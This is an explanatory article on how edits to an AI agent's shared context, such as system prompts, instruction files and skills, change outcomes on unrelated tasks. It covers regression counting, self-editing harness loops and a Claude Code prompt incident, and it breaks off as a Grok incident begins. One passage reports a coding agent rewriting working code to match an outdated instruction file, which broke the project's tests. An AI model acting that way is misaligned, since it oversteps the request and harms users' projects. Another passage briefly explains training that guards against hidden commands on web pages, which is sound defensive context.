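# The blast radius of edits to shared knowledge in multi-task AI agents

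## What AI agents share between tasks and how it is edited

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, book appointments and compile reports, and one agent often does several of these jobs. Much of the text it reads is the same for every job, including the operator's standing instructions, tool descriptions and notes from earlier work. When the agent makes a mistake, the easiest correction is often to edit this shared text. Because the agent also uses the text for its other jobs, a correction meant for one task can improve or worsen the results of another. An edit's blast radius is the set of tasks whose results it changes.

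At a hypothetical small company, an office agent pays refunds, schedules appointments and e-mails a sales report to the managers every Monday. After the agent refunds the wrong order, the office manager adds a line to its instructions: "Confirm the details with the customer before you do anything irreversible." The manager had refunds in mind, but the line doesn't mention them.

### How the context for one task comes together

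The software around an agent runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool, for instance to run a command, the software makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user with no tool call. One user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

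A model's context is all the text it reads when it produces its next step. In a Codex conversation, the context starts with a system message, the tool definitions and a set of instructions. These are followed by a note on file and network permissions, any extra instructions from the developer or the user, the current folder, and finally the user's request. In Bolin's example, the request is one sentence asking for a diagram, and nearly everything before it would have been there for any other request in the same folder. The office agent works the same way. When a customer writes "Can I come in on Thursday?", the harness adds the rest of the context, including the new line about irreversible steps.

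Codex resends the full history at every step because each request to the model is stateless, meaning that the server needs no record of earlier requests. Similarly, most agents reset when a task ends and lose whatever they learned in it, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026). Anything that should survive has to be stored and loaded again as text or code.

Retraining is the other way to change an agent. It alters the model's weights, the numbers that turn its input into its output. If the weights stay the same, the agent's behavior can change only through the text in its context, the code around it, or chance in how the model picks its words. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) states that the model "acts only on what is in its limited input window".

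An agent's harness is the part engineers can edit without retraining the model: its prompts, tools, memory and control code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the software layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited the harnesses of three models without changing their weights. The success rate of one model, MiniMax M2.5, rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on a set of command-line tasks whose failures had not been used to write the edits.

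Code controls an agent more reliably than text does. Control code that blocks every refund above 500 dollars works every time, while a sentence asking the agent to be careful with large refunds only shifts what it tends to do, and may shift other behavior as well. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, warns that the model treats users' instruction files "as context, not enforced configuration".

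### The kinds of shared context

Shared context is any text that an agent reads in more than one task. Some of it is loaded at the start of every task. The rest stays in storage until the agent or the harness fetches it.

| Kind of text | Usual author | When it enters the context | In the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers or the operator | Always | The agent's role and tone, and the new line |
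| Standing instruction file | Users and their teams | Always for the main file; on demand for files in subfolders | Opening hours, house style for letters |
| Tool description | The tool's developer | Always, unless the developer defers it | What the refund tool does and which order number it needs |
| Memory file | The agent itself | An index always; detailed notes on demand | "Mr Lind prefers mornings" |
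| Playbook | An automatic process that reviews past tasks | Often in full; some systems choose one for each task | "Check for a duplicate order first" |
| Skill | Users, developers or vendors | Name and description always; the body when a task calls for it | The procedure for the Monday report |
| Environment manual | Often the agent, after trial and error | An index always; entries on demand | How the booking software reacts to a double booking |

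The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions and comes before every task. Operators write it without knowing what the next user will ask, so it cannot be as specific as a prompt for a single request, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Anthropic gives an example similar to the refund line. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model to write no comments in code by default. This rule reduced the many incorrect comments that older models produced, but it was wrong for users who liked comments and for very complex code. The developers accepted this tradeoff at the time, but have since removed over 80% of the system prompt for newer models, with no measurable loss on their coding evaluations.

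Standing instruction files do a similar job at the narrower level of a project or team. Claude Code's is called CLAUDE.md. Many other coding agents read a file named AGENTS.md, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and more than 60,000 open-source projects have adopted. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) lists Cursor, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and others that read this file, so one edit can reach several companies' products at once. Claude Code loads the main CLAUDE.md into its context at the start of each session and keeps it there, but it loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when it opens a file in that folder.

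A tool description explains in plain words what a tool does, when to use it and what input it takes. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a developer supplies tools to one of Anthropic's models, the company's servers combine all the tool definitions and the operator's text into a single system prompt. The office agent therefore has the refund tool's description in its prompt even while it books a haircut. Developers with many tools can defer some, which keeps their descriptions out of the prompt until the model searches for them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* recommends keeping the three to five most used tools always loaded.

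The agent usually writes its own memory files. Claude Code saves notes on user preferences, corrections, work in progress and where to find things. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation, and the model opens the detailed notes when it needs them. The model also decides what to save, so a user may not know that a remark made during one task has been saved for later ones.

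A playbook is a list of lessons drawn from past tasks. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one model has three roles. It attempts tasks, extracts lessons from what went right and wrong, and files each lesson as a separate item with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled. A lesson from one sort of task may be bad advice for another, so the system in *RIZZ* (2026) keeps local playbooks for groups of similar tasks alongside a global one, and requires evidence from several groups before a lesson moves to the global one.

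A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular procedure. According to Anthropic's *Why use Skills*, the skill's name and a short description are in the system prompt from the start, and the agent loads the instructions when a task triggers them. A skill can also contain files for rarer cases. For example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its advice on filling in forms in a separate file, which the agent opens only when it has a form to fill in.

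An environment manual describes how a piece of software, a codebase or a simulated world behaves. In *AutoManual* (2024), agents worked out rules by interacting with an environment, and another agent sorted the rules by situation and wrote them up as a manual. The design in *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) always shows the agent a list of signatures, which are short headings for the objects and procedures it has learned about. The agent looks up the full entry when it is unsure, for example about the exact wording of a command.

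### How the refund line enters the other two jobs

The office manager's line is in the system prompt, so the agent reads it in all three jobs. In the refund job, the line works as the manager intended. The agent writes back to the customer, names the order and the amount, and pays the refund after the customer says yes.

In scheduling, when a customer asked for Thursday at ten, the agent used to book the slot and send an invitation. Because an invitation can't be unsent, the agent may now ask for confirmation first, and someone else may take the slot before the customer answers. The same line could also help with scheduling. If a customer with two bookings asks to cancel "my appointment", an agent that checks first will not cancel the wrong one.

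The Monday report runs at six in the morning with no customer in the conversation, and e-mailing it to the managers is also irreversible. The wording doesn't make clear what the agent will do in this case. It might stop and wait for an answer that never comes, leaving the managers without a report, or it might take the word "customer" literally, find none, and send the report as before.

Listing the tasks that read an edited line is much easier than knowing which of them the edit changes. An edit can also leave a task's result the same but increase the work needed to reach it. When Anthropic's staff read records of their own use of Claude Code, they found requests in which the system prompt, a skill and the user gave conflicting instructions about comments. The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so.

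One way to limit an edit's reach is to put it in a skill. If the manager had put the line into a skill for refunds, the agent would have read only the skill's name and description when doing the other two jobs.

### Who makes the edits

Developers edit system prompts and tool descriptions, and users edit the files of their own projects, usually in response to a particular failure. Anthropic's documentation advises users to add to CLAUDE.md when the agent repeats a mistake, or when they type a correction they also typed last session. This advice is sensible for any single line, but over months it produces long files. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) observes that in a shared project every team appends its own instructions and nobody deletes any. Every line loads for every engineer on the project, relevant or not. If two lines contradict each other, the model may follow either.

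The agent also edits shared knowledge through its memory files. More and more research systems leave the editing to an automatic loop that reads failures, proposes a revision and keeps it if a score rises. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides such loops into four stages: diagnose, propose, validate and deploy. In some loops the agent's own model writes the edits, while others use a separate coding model, which is necessary when the agent's model is small.

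One round of the loop in *Self-Harness* goes as follows.

1. The software runs the agent on a set of test tasks, records every step and checks whether each task succeeded.
2. It groups the failures by cause. Two tasks may both have run out of time, one because the agent repeated a failing command and one because it never stopped exploring. These go into different groups, since they need different remedies.
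3. The agent's own model receives the groups, along with examples of behaviour that works and should stay, and a summary of earlier attempts. It proposes several small edits. Each comes with a note on the failure it addresses, the part of the harness it changes and what it might break.
4. The software tests every proposal on the original tasks and on held-out tasks, whose records the model never saw while it wrote the edits.
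5. An edit passes if the success rate falls on neither set and rises on at least one.
6. The software merges the edits that passed into the harness, and the next round starts from there.

If the office agent ran under this loop, the first step might find five refunds that the agent paid before checking the order. The second would group them together, and the third might well produce the manager's line or something close to it. The fifth step compares success rates for whole sets of tasks and doesn't count repairs and regressions separately, so a line that fixed five refunds and broke three bookings could pass.

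Grouping the failures also helps avoid writing rules against problems that never existed. A single failed task may come from a flaw in the harness or from a random slip, such as a mistyped search pattern, and it is seldom possible to tell which from one record. Loops that write a new rule after each failure therefore tend to collect these unnecessary rules. Shah and Kathrotia report that over many rounds, the instruction files keep growing and fill up with contradictions.

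### Why agents share text at all

The company could give each job its own instructions, so that the refund line would affect only refunds. But many corrections help every job. If the agent learns that the office closes at four on Fridays, it will book better appointments, promise refunds for the right day and stop flagging quiet Friday evenings in the sales report. With separate instructions, it would have to make a mistake in each of the three jobs to learn this, unless somebody foresaw the problem.

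There is evidence that lessons carry over between tasks. The playbooks in *Agentic Context Engineering* improved performance on agent tasks by an average of 10.6% over competing methods. An average can include tasks that got worse, however, and Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may repeat a procedure distilled from one success in a situation it does not fit. Still, a correction would hardly be worth storing if it helped only with the task that prompted it.

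Sharing also saves money, because providers can reuse earlier computation when a prompt begins with exactly the same text as a previous one. Developers therefore put standing instructions at the top and the user's request at the bottom.

Separate copies of the same instructions become inconsistent when someone updates one and not the others. If an office manager keeps three sets of instructions for AI agents, they have to update all three whenever the opening hours change. If they miss the scheduling agent's copy, that agent will keep booking people for five o'clock on Fridays, when the office is closed. Claude Code's documentation shows teams that use several coding agents how to point them all at one AGENTS.md, so that they have a single file to maintain.

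## What the blast radius of an edit is and how to count it

The office manager's line about irreversible steps is in the agent's context for refunds, bookings and the Monday report, but it may change the results of only one or two of these tasks. To find out which, the manager needs a definition of a changed result that allows for chance, because an agent can succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next with no edit in between.

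### A definition based on chances of success

Let p(t) be the chance that the agent succeeds at task t before an edit, and p′(t) the chance afterwards. If the agent could attempt the task thousands of times from the same starting point, p(t) would be the share of attempts that succeed. The blast radius of the edit is the set of tasks for which

|p′(t) − p(t)| > δ

where δ is a threshold that the people running the agent choose. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, a booking task whose chance of success falls from 90% to 60% is inside the radius. One that falls from 90% to 85% is outside. Improvements count in the same way as losses.

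A threshold of zero would be useless, because almost any added sentence slightly changes the model's wording and nearly every task would count. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) used a threshold of 20 points to compare successive OpenAI models and checked how much this choice mattered. For one pair of models on a set of hard mathematics problems, 25% of the problems counted as changed at a threshold of 10 points and 18% at 25 points.

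The blast radius of an edit is the set of tasks it changes, as distinct from the tasks in which the agent reads the edited text and the tasks the author meant to change. In the office, the agent reads the line in every task and the manager meant it for refunds, but it might change most refunds and some bookings. If the agent already confirms large refunds, they fall outside the blast radius because the line doesn't change how the agent handles them.

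*SkillFocus* (2026) measured the effects of an edit that spread beyond its target. The system improves an agent's skill by choosing one weak ability and rewriting the skill to strengthen it. After one accepted rewrite of a spreadsheet skill, performance improved on the tasks that needed the chosen ability, but it changed more on the other tasks. The chosen ability guides the rewrite but does not limit which tasks the rewrite affects.

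It can also be unclear whether a task reads an edited text, because an agent that never opens a skill still reads its description. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) examined 81 cases in which an agent answered a question correctly without skills but failed with them. In 14 of these, the agent hadn't opened any skill, and Tank and Nama attribute the failures to the descriptions alone. They inferred this from records of the runs and did not test it by removing the descriptions, so the figure is tentative.

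### Where the term comes from

A blast radius was originally the distance within which an explosion does damage. Engineers who run large online services borrowed the term for the part of a system that a failure affects. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019, describes the practice of deliberately causing failures in a live system, for example by crashing servers, to find its weaknesses. One of its principles is "Minimize Blast Radius", which requires engineers to contain the harm to customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls the same idea "scope of impact". Its *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) recommends splitting a service into independent copies, called cells. If ten cells share the requests equally and one fails, 90% of the requests are unaffected.

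In these uses, the blast radius includes only damage, but an edit to an agent's instructions also has unplanned good effects. The effects of an edit are also harder to trace. An engineer can look up which requests went to the failed cell, but there is no similar list of the tasks affected by a sentence in a system prompt.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, apply the term to agents and define it as the share of a fixed set of test tasks whose outcome changes while an edit is live. They count these changes because restoring the old prompt can't take back results that customers have already received. Their software wrote edits to the system prompt of an airline's customer service agent, and they measured three of the edits on 50 simulated tasks. On average, an edit changed the outcome of 17% of the tasks, on top of the 8% that changed with no edit. Three edits to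 one agent are a small sample, but the effect was clear for each.

In 2015, long before there were agents, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, named the underlying problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model mixes all its inputs together, so if the values of one input shift, the model may adapt by changing how much it relies on all the others. The paper applies the principle to training settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment. Its explanation assumes that the model keeps learning, whereas an agent's weights stay fixed when someone edits its prompt. The principle still describes agents fairly well, because the model reads all the text in its context together. But "everything" is an exaggeration, since most of Wang and Qi's tasks came out the same.

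Sculley and colleagues also warned about undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge. Through such systems, an edit can affect tasks that don't read it. Suppose head office has a program that counts confirmed bookings in the calendar to plan staffing. The program never reads the agent's prompt, but it will schedule too few people if the new line leaves more bookings waiting for a customer's answer.

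### Repairs, regressions and net change

A repair is a task that fails before an edit and succeeds after it. A regression is a task that succeeds before the edit and fails after it. The net change is the number of repairs minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of tasks. This equals the change in the success rate.

Suppose the company tests the manager's line on 200 tasks, once without the line and once with it.

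| | Succeeds after the edit | Fails after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Failed before | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The success rate rises from 70% to 73%, a net gain of six tasks. After the line was added, 34 tasks changed outcome, with 20 newly succeeding and 14 newly failing. A manager who sees only the two success rates can't tell this from six repairs and no regressions, or from 60 repairs and 54 regressions, because the net gain is the same.

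Real edits produce similar figures. Tank and Nama tested agents with and without libraries of automatically written skills on 486 office tasks, which were either questions about US Treasury documents or edits to spreadsheets. They tested three agents with three libraries each on both kinds of task, which gave 18 comparisons. In total, the libraries repaired 553 tasks and broke 324, and every library broke some. In one comparison, a library repaired 45 spreadsheet tasks and broke 41, which raised the success rate by one percentage point.

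Counting broken tasks as well as repaired ones can also change how the libraries rank. On the document questions, the three libraries for one agent repaired 10, 11 and 12 tasks but broke 2, 4 and 7, respectively, so the library with the fewest repairs had the largest net gain. Because Tank and Nama ran each condition only once, an unknown part of all these counts is due to chance.

Where the regressions fall also matters. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, argue that one failed test is weak evidence about a system built on a language model, while an overall score is too general to help a developer. They count by slices, groups of related tests on which the system performs similarly. If 10 of the 14 regressions in the example were among 50 booking tasks, the company would know to examine those tasks first.

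Regressions do cluster in this way, at least in the older models that Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) tested. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, they had OpenAI models label discussions on the coding site GitHub as toxic or harmless. When one model replaced another, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data.

### Outcomes that change without an edit

A no-edit flip is a change of outcome between two runs of an unchanged system. It happens because a model picks its words partly at random. Some variation remains even when developers set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and that this small difference leads to different ways of solving the task. Success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0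 points depending on which run the researchers picked.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs under identical conditions have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 80%, the first run succeeds and the second fails 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and the reverse is equally likely, so the outcome changes 32% of the time. It changes 50% of the time at p = 50%, 9.5% at 95% and 2% at 99%. Most outcome changes that occur without an edit come from tasks the agent can do, but not reliably.

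Flips in the two directions are equally likely, so they tend to cancel out in the success rate. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports two runs of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 278 tasks that involve operating parts of web pages, such as sliders and menus. The model saw only screenshots. It succeeded at 52.5% of the tasks in both runs, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome, 24 in each direction.

Outcomes flip less often with better models and tools. Another model in the same test, Gemini 3 Flash, changed outcome on only 2.5% of the tasks when it could also read the structure of the page. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did 50 desktop computer tasks five times each. It got full marks every time on 40 tasks and never on five. Based on the other five, two runs would disagree on about two of the 50 tasks, or 4%. The rate depends so much on the model and the tasks that a company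 has to measure it on its own agent.

To estimate how many results change by chance, the office company runs its 200 tasks again without the new line. Suppose six tasks that succeeded the first time now fail, and six that failed now succeed. The run with the new line had 20 repairs and 14 regressions, so about 14 repairs and 8 regressions are more than chance would explain. The net change is still six tasks, because the chance repairs and regressions cancel out.

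This subtraction tells the company that about 8 of the 14 regressions are due to the edit, but not which 8. It also doesn't give the size of the blast radius. When an edit lowers a task's chance of success from p to p′, the task adds p(p − p′) to the expected number of regressions above chance. A task that always worked and now never does adds 1, while a task that falls from 90% to 60% adds only 0.27. The 8 extra regressions could therefore come from 8 tasks that broke completely or from about 30 that became less reliable. The company can distinguish these cases only by running each task repeatedly.

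#### Re-evaluations of self-editing memory systems

In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured no-edit flips in four automatic editing loops that revise the system an agent uses to store and look up past conversations. Each loop tests each version only once and keeps an edit if the score on a set of questions rises.

Fang and colleagues took the version that each loop had selected and tested it three more times without changing anything. On one benchmark of long conversations, between 2.4% and 10.8% of the questions changed outcome from one test to the next. The rates were highest for the two methods in which a second model judged the answers. For one of these methods, MemPro, most of the variation came from the answers rather than the judge. When the judge marked the same answers again, only 0.4% of the verdicts changed, compared with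 7.5% when the system wrote new answers from the same memory.

They then compared the gains that the loops had accepted with the ordinary variation in the score. They tested an unchanged version repeatedly and used the results to calculate a noise band of two standard deviations on either side of zero. Depending on the method, between 50% and 96% of the accepted steps fell inside the band, including 22 of 23 for MemPro. Some of these edits may well have helped, but MemPro's band was 4.7 points, so a real gain of two points would look the same as no gain.

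The repairs from later rounds were especially doubtful. Fang and colleagues took 98 repairs that MemPro had recorded late in its runs and tested the versions before and after each edit three times. Only 4 questions were wrong in all three tests before the edit and right in all three after. A question whose chance of a right answer rose from 30% to 80% would pass this test less than a third of the time, so the other 94 repairs may not all have been chance, but the result does show that very few were complete and dependable fixes.

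Fang and colleagues also subtracted no-edit flips from the counts of repairs and regressions, as in the office example. For one method, EvolveMem, repairs above chance fell from 4.0% of the questions per edit in the first half of the runs to 1.9% in the second half. Regressions above chance rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, so the later edits broke slightly more answers than they fixed. They argue that regressions rose largely because each edit changed a component that all questions share.

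The number of regressions also depends on how strictly they are counted. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports on 27 accepted edits to narrow skills in a simulated household. None caused a stable regression, where the old version succeeds and the new one fails across repeated trials. Eight caused a failure in at least one trial of a task that had been stable before. The first count misses tasks that became less reliable, and the second probably includes some chance failures, so the true number is likely between zero and eight.

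### Prompt sensitivity, model updates and break-ins

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's results on a given task to depend on how someone words or arranges the request. Ma and colleagues give an example from 2022, in which one OpenAI model classified 80.3% of a set of online comments correctly when the instruction came before the comment, and 58.7% when it came after. The blast radius instead concerns how one edit affects many tasks. Edits will tend to have larger blast radii in a model that is sensitive to wording. But they would have blast radii even in a model that ignored harmless rewording, since its behavior should change when the meaning of its instructions changes.

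Switching to a new model can cause regressions even when all the text stays the same. Researchers first studied this in image recognition, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) called such regressions "negative flips". Its example is a photo app that makes new mistakes on a user's old photos after an update, which feels like a step backward even if the app makes fewer mistakes overall. The researchers also compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images.

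To measure negative flips in recent language models, Xu and Wu put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and estimated p(t) for every question. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. As a check, they shuffled the model labels at random and found no reliable changes. With the correct labels, they found both reliable improvements and reliable regressions in all nine comparisons. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for instance, the score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, while 11.3% of the questions improved and 8.3% got worse.

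Xu and Wu's nine comparisons contained 202 reliable regressions, and testing each version once would have missed more than half of them. When they picked one answer per model at random, a right answer turned wrong in 87 of these cases. The outcome stayed the same in 105, and a wrong answer turned right in 10.

Edits and model updates also interact. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with a plain instruction but raised it by 5.1 points when the prompt also contained two examples. A company that edits its instructions and changes models in the same week cannot tell which change caused a regression, and a blast radius measured on the old model may not hold for the new one.

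In computer security, the blast radius of a break-in is the damage an intruder could do from one compromised component. If someone steals the refund tool's password, security engineers count everything it gives access to, because the thief could misuse any of it. The equivalent for an edit would be every task that reads the edited text, which can be many more tasks than the edit changes.

### Cases where the count is difficult

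An edit can make a task more expensive without changing its chance of success. For example, the agent might still book every appointment correctly, but at twice the cost because it exchanges extra messages with the customer. The definition above leaves such tasks out. They belong in the blast radius, so the definition should also apply to cost, with a threshold such as a 25% increase. Averages can hide larger increases in the longest exchanges. On the instruction-following test, the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the median length of a request and its answer by 13%, but the 95th percentile by 68%, according to Xu and Wu's figures.

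Whether a task is in the blast radius also depends on who uses the result, because a change in behavior can matter to some users and not to others. For the same test and the same switch between models, the score fell by 3.9 points when the marking required the exact format and by 0.04 points when it allowed superficial differences. If the Monday report has an extra heading, the managers won't mind, but a program that copies figures out of it may fail.

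Some changes outside the target are correct. If the manager adds the early closing time on Fridays after a failed booking, the agent's refund promises and sales report should change too. Both tasks are then in the blast radius, even though the manager was thinking only of bookings. But if the test for the report still requires a warning about quiet Friday evenings, a correct report will fail it, so someone has to read the failed test before counting it as a regression. It is harder to notice when a task should have changed but didn't. If the agent goes on promising refunds for five o'clock on Fridays, that task is outside the blast radius because it did not change, even though it should have. Researchers face the same difficulty when they edit a fact inside a model's weights and other facts should change as a result.

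The hardest case to count is a rare one with serious consequences. Suppose the manager, tired of delays, adds "Don't ask customers unnecessary questions." Bookings become faster, but when someone pretending to be a customer asks for a refund to a new bank account, the agent skips the question that would have exposed the fraud. If one request in a thousand is like this, a random set of 200 test tasks has an 82% chance of containing none. The measured blast radius would then leave out such requests, even though the edit affects them. Wang and Qi therefore treat their own measure as a lower bound, and say that a platform must track real side effects, such as an issued refund, at the point where the agent calls its tools.

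A threshold of 20 points is also far too large for such a task. If the agent used to stop 99.9% of fraudulent refunds and now stops 99%, its chance of success has fallen by less than one point, but ten times as many frauds succeed. The company can set a much smaller threshold for refunds to new accounts, but it would then need hundreds of test runs to detect the change, and somebody would have to think of the case beforehand.

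## System prompts and standing instruction files

An agent reads its system prompt and main instruction file before every task, so an edit to either one can affect all of its work. Instruction files are now common in software projects. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects.

### Instructions that are wrong for some tasks

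An instruction can be right for most tasks and wrong for the rest. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, described one in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model always to verify changes to the user interface. This makes sense for a new page layout, but starting the whole program to check a few words of replaced text wastes time. When Wu's team reviewed the prompt, it found a few statements that were true about 90% of the time but were included for every task. The team rewrote the rule to cover only larger changes. Wu wasn't satisfied with that wording either, because it doesn't define a large change.

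Instructions irrelevant to the task may still take up some of the model's attention. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose software leaves out sections of the system prompt that don't apply. Its designers argue that irrelevant instructions dilute the important ones and make behavior noisier. There was little sign of this in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code between 0 and 50 rules while it fixed bugs. Its average success rate stayed between 59% and 67% and did not decline as the number of rules grew.

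The drawbacks of a standing instruction are easier to see when the agent follows it. A rule to run tests adds steps to every programming task, and a word limit can remove text that the model needed.

### Conflicts between instructions

Long prompts can contradict themselves. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) analyzed the February 2026 version of Claude Code's system prompt, which ran to 1,490 lines. The general instructions told the model to "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite, a tool that keeps a list of the steps in a task. The instructions for saving finished code and submitting it for review told it to "NEVER use" the same tool. Whoever wrote the general rule was probably not thinking of those two jobs.

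Mason found four such contradictions and 13 cases in which the same rule appeared in two or three places, worded slightly differently. These copies can become inconsistent when a developer edits only one. Mason's method examines the text and not the agent's behavior, so it doesn't measure how often these conflicts caused mistakes.

When instructions conflict, which one a model follows depends partly on where each appears. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with contradictory rules in different places. The models generally followed rules in the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's request over rules in tool and skill descriptions. This was a pilot with only four conflicts. If the result holds more widely, a new line in a system prompt will usually override any tool description it contradicts, including in tasks that the line's author never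 considered.

An instruction file can also conflict with the project it describes when the code changes and the file doesn't. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects, each with an outdated instruction file. In one, the file required print statements for progress messages, while all the existing code used a logging system. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each project, and 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

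Xu and Wu attribute this to training. Developers train models to rank instructions above anything a tool returns, so that a hidden command on a web page can't take over the agent. The instruction file is given to the model as an instruction, but the model sees the code only as the output of a file-reading tool.

Xu and Wu reversed the result by adding a sentence to the user's personal instruction file that gave existing code precedence over documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests. But in all 40 test projects, the code was current and the project's own instruction file was out of date, while the personal file applies to all of a user's projects. If a team has just written down a new convention and hasn't converted its old code yet, the same sentence would probably make agents continue in the old style.

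### The length limit in Claude Code

In April 2026, a 22-word addition to Claude Code's system prompt made it worse at programming. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company was preparing to release Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. This helped the model with hard problems. To shorten its output, the developers took several measures, including adding a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

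The developers tested the change for several weeks and saw no regressions in their evaluations. They released it with the new model on April 16. Anthropic was already investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality. As part of that investigation, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic reversed the change on April 20.

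Anthropic doesn't explain why a limit on length led to worse code. One plausible reason is that the model works out its next step partly in the text between tool calls, and 25 words left too little room. The exception for tasks that need more detail applied only to the final response. The line was also in the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though it wasn't written for them.

If the engineers ran many evaluations, a drop on one could be chance. Suppose each evaluation had 500 tasks and 10% of the outcomes changed between two runs of the same prompt. The score would then fall by 3 points or more in about 2% of comparisons. With 20 evaluations, the chance of at least one such fall would be about one in three. But the chance of the same evaluation falling that far for both models would be below 1%, so the length limit probably caused the drop.

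Anthropic's report also covers two faults that did not involve shared text. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasons before answering, and restored the old default on April 7 after complaints. On March 26, it released code that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the code cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

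These two faults overlapped for 12 days, and the length limit took effect six days after the second ended. After Anthropic corrected the default setting, users who resumed old sessions still had a forgetful agent. Each fault affected different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that no single release could explain. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and the company could not at first reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of Claude Code.

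### A much larger cut with no measurable loss

Three months later, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of the same system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the text moved elsewhere. The code review instructions, for example, became a skill. Other rules became shorter and less strict. Anthropic replaced several restrictions on comments with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. Older models still get the full prompt, according to Wu.

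The number of words in an edit is therefore a poor guide to its effect. The instruction limiting length was about 130 characters long, while the whole prompt Mason analyzed had 78,000. But the instruction conflicted with how Opus 4.7 usually wrote, and it applied whenever the model wrote between tool calls. Much of what Anthropic removed in July was guidance that the newer models no longer needed.

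Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. They identified rules that go against what models do without instructions, and all 12 models followed these rules 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points less often than rules in general. This suggests that models comply with some of the other rules only because they would have behaved that way anyway. Deleting such a rule changes little, even if the rule is long.

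The unchanged score doesn't rule out side effects from the July cut, since repairs and regressions may have cancelled each other out. The evaluations also don't cover everything people do with Claude Code, and the length limit had passed the first set.

Wu told Willison that the team did not have "complete confidence" that a change to the system prompt was an improvement. Its main evaluations measure whether Claude Code finishes a fully specified programming task. They can miss behavior that users dislike, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. The team is writing separate tests for such behavior as complaints come in. Anthropic also adopted stricter checks for prompt changes after the April incident.

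### Grok's replies to unrelated questions

Two incidents in 2025 involved Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X and is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 14, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One of these conversations began when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

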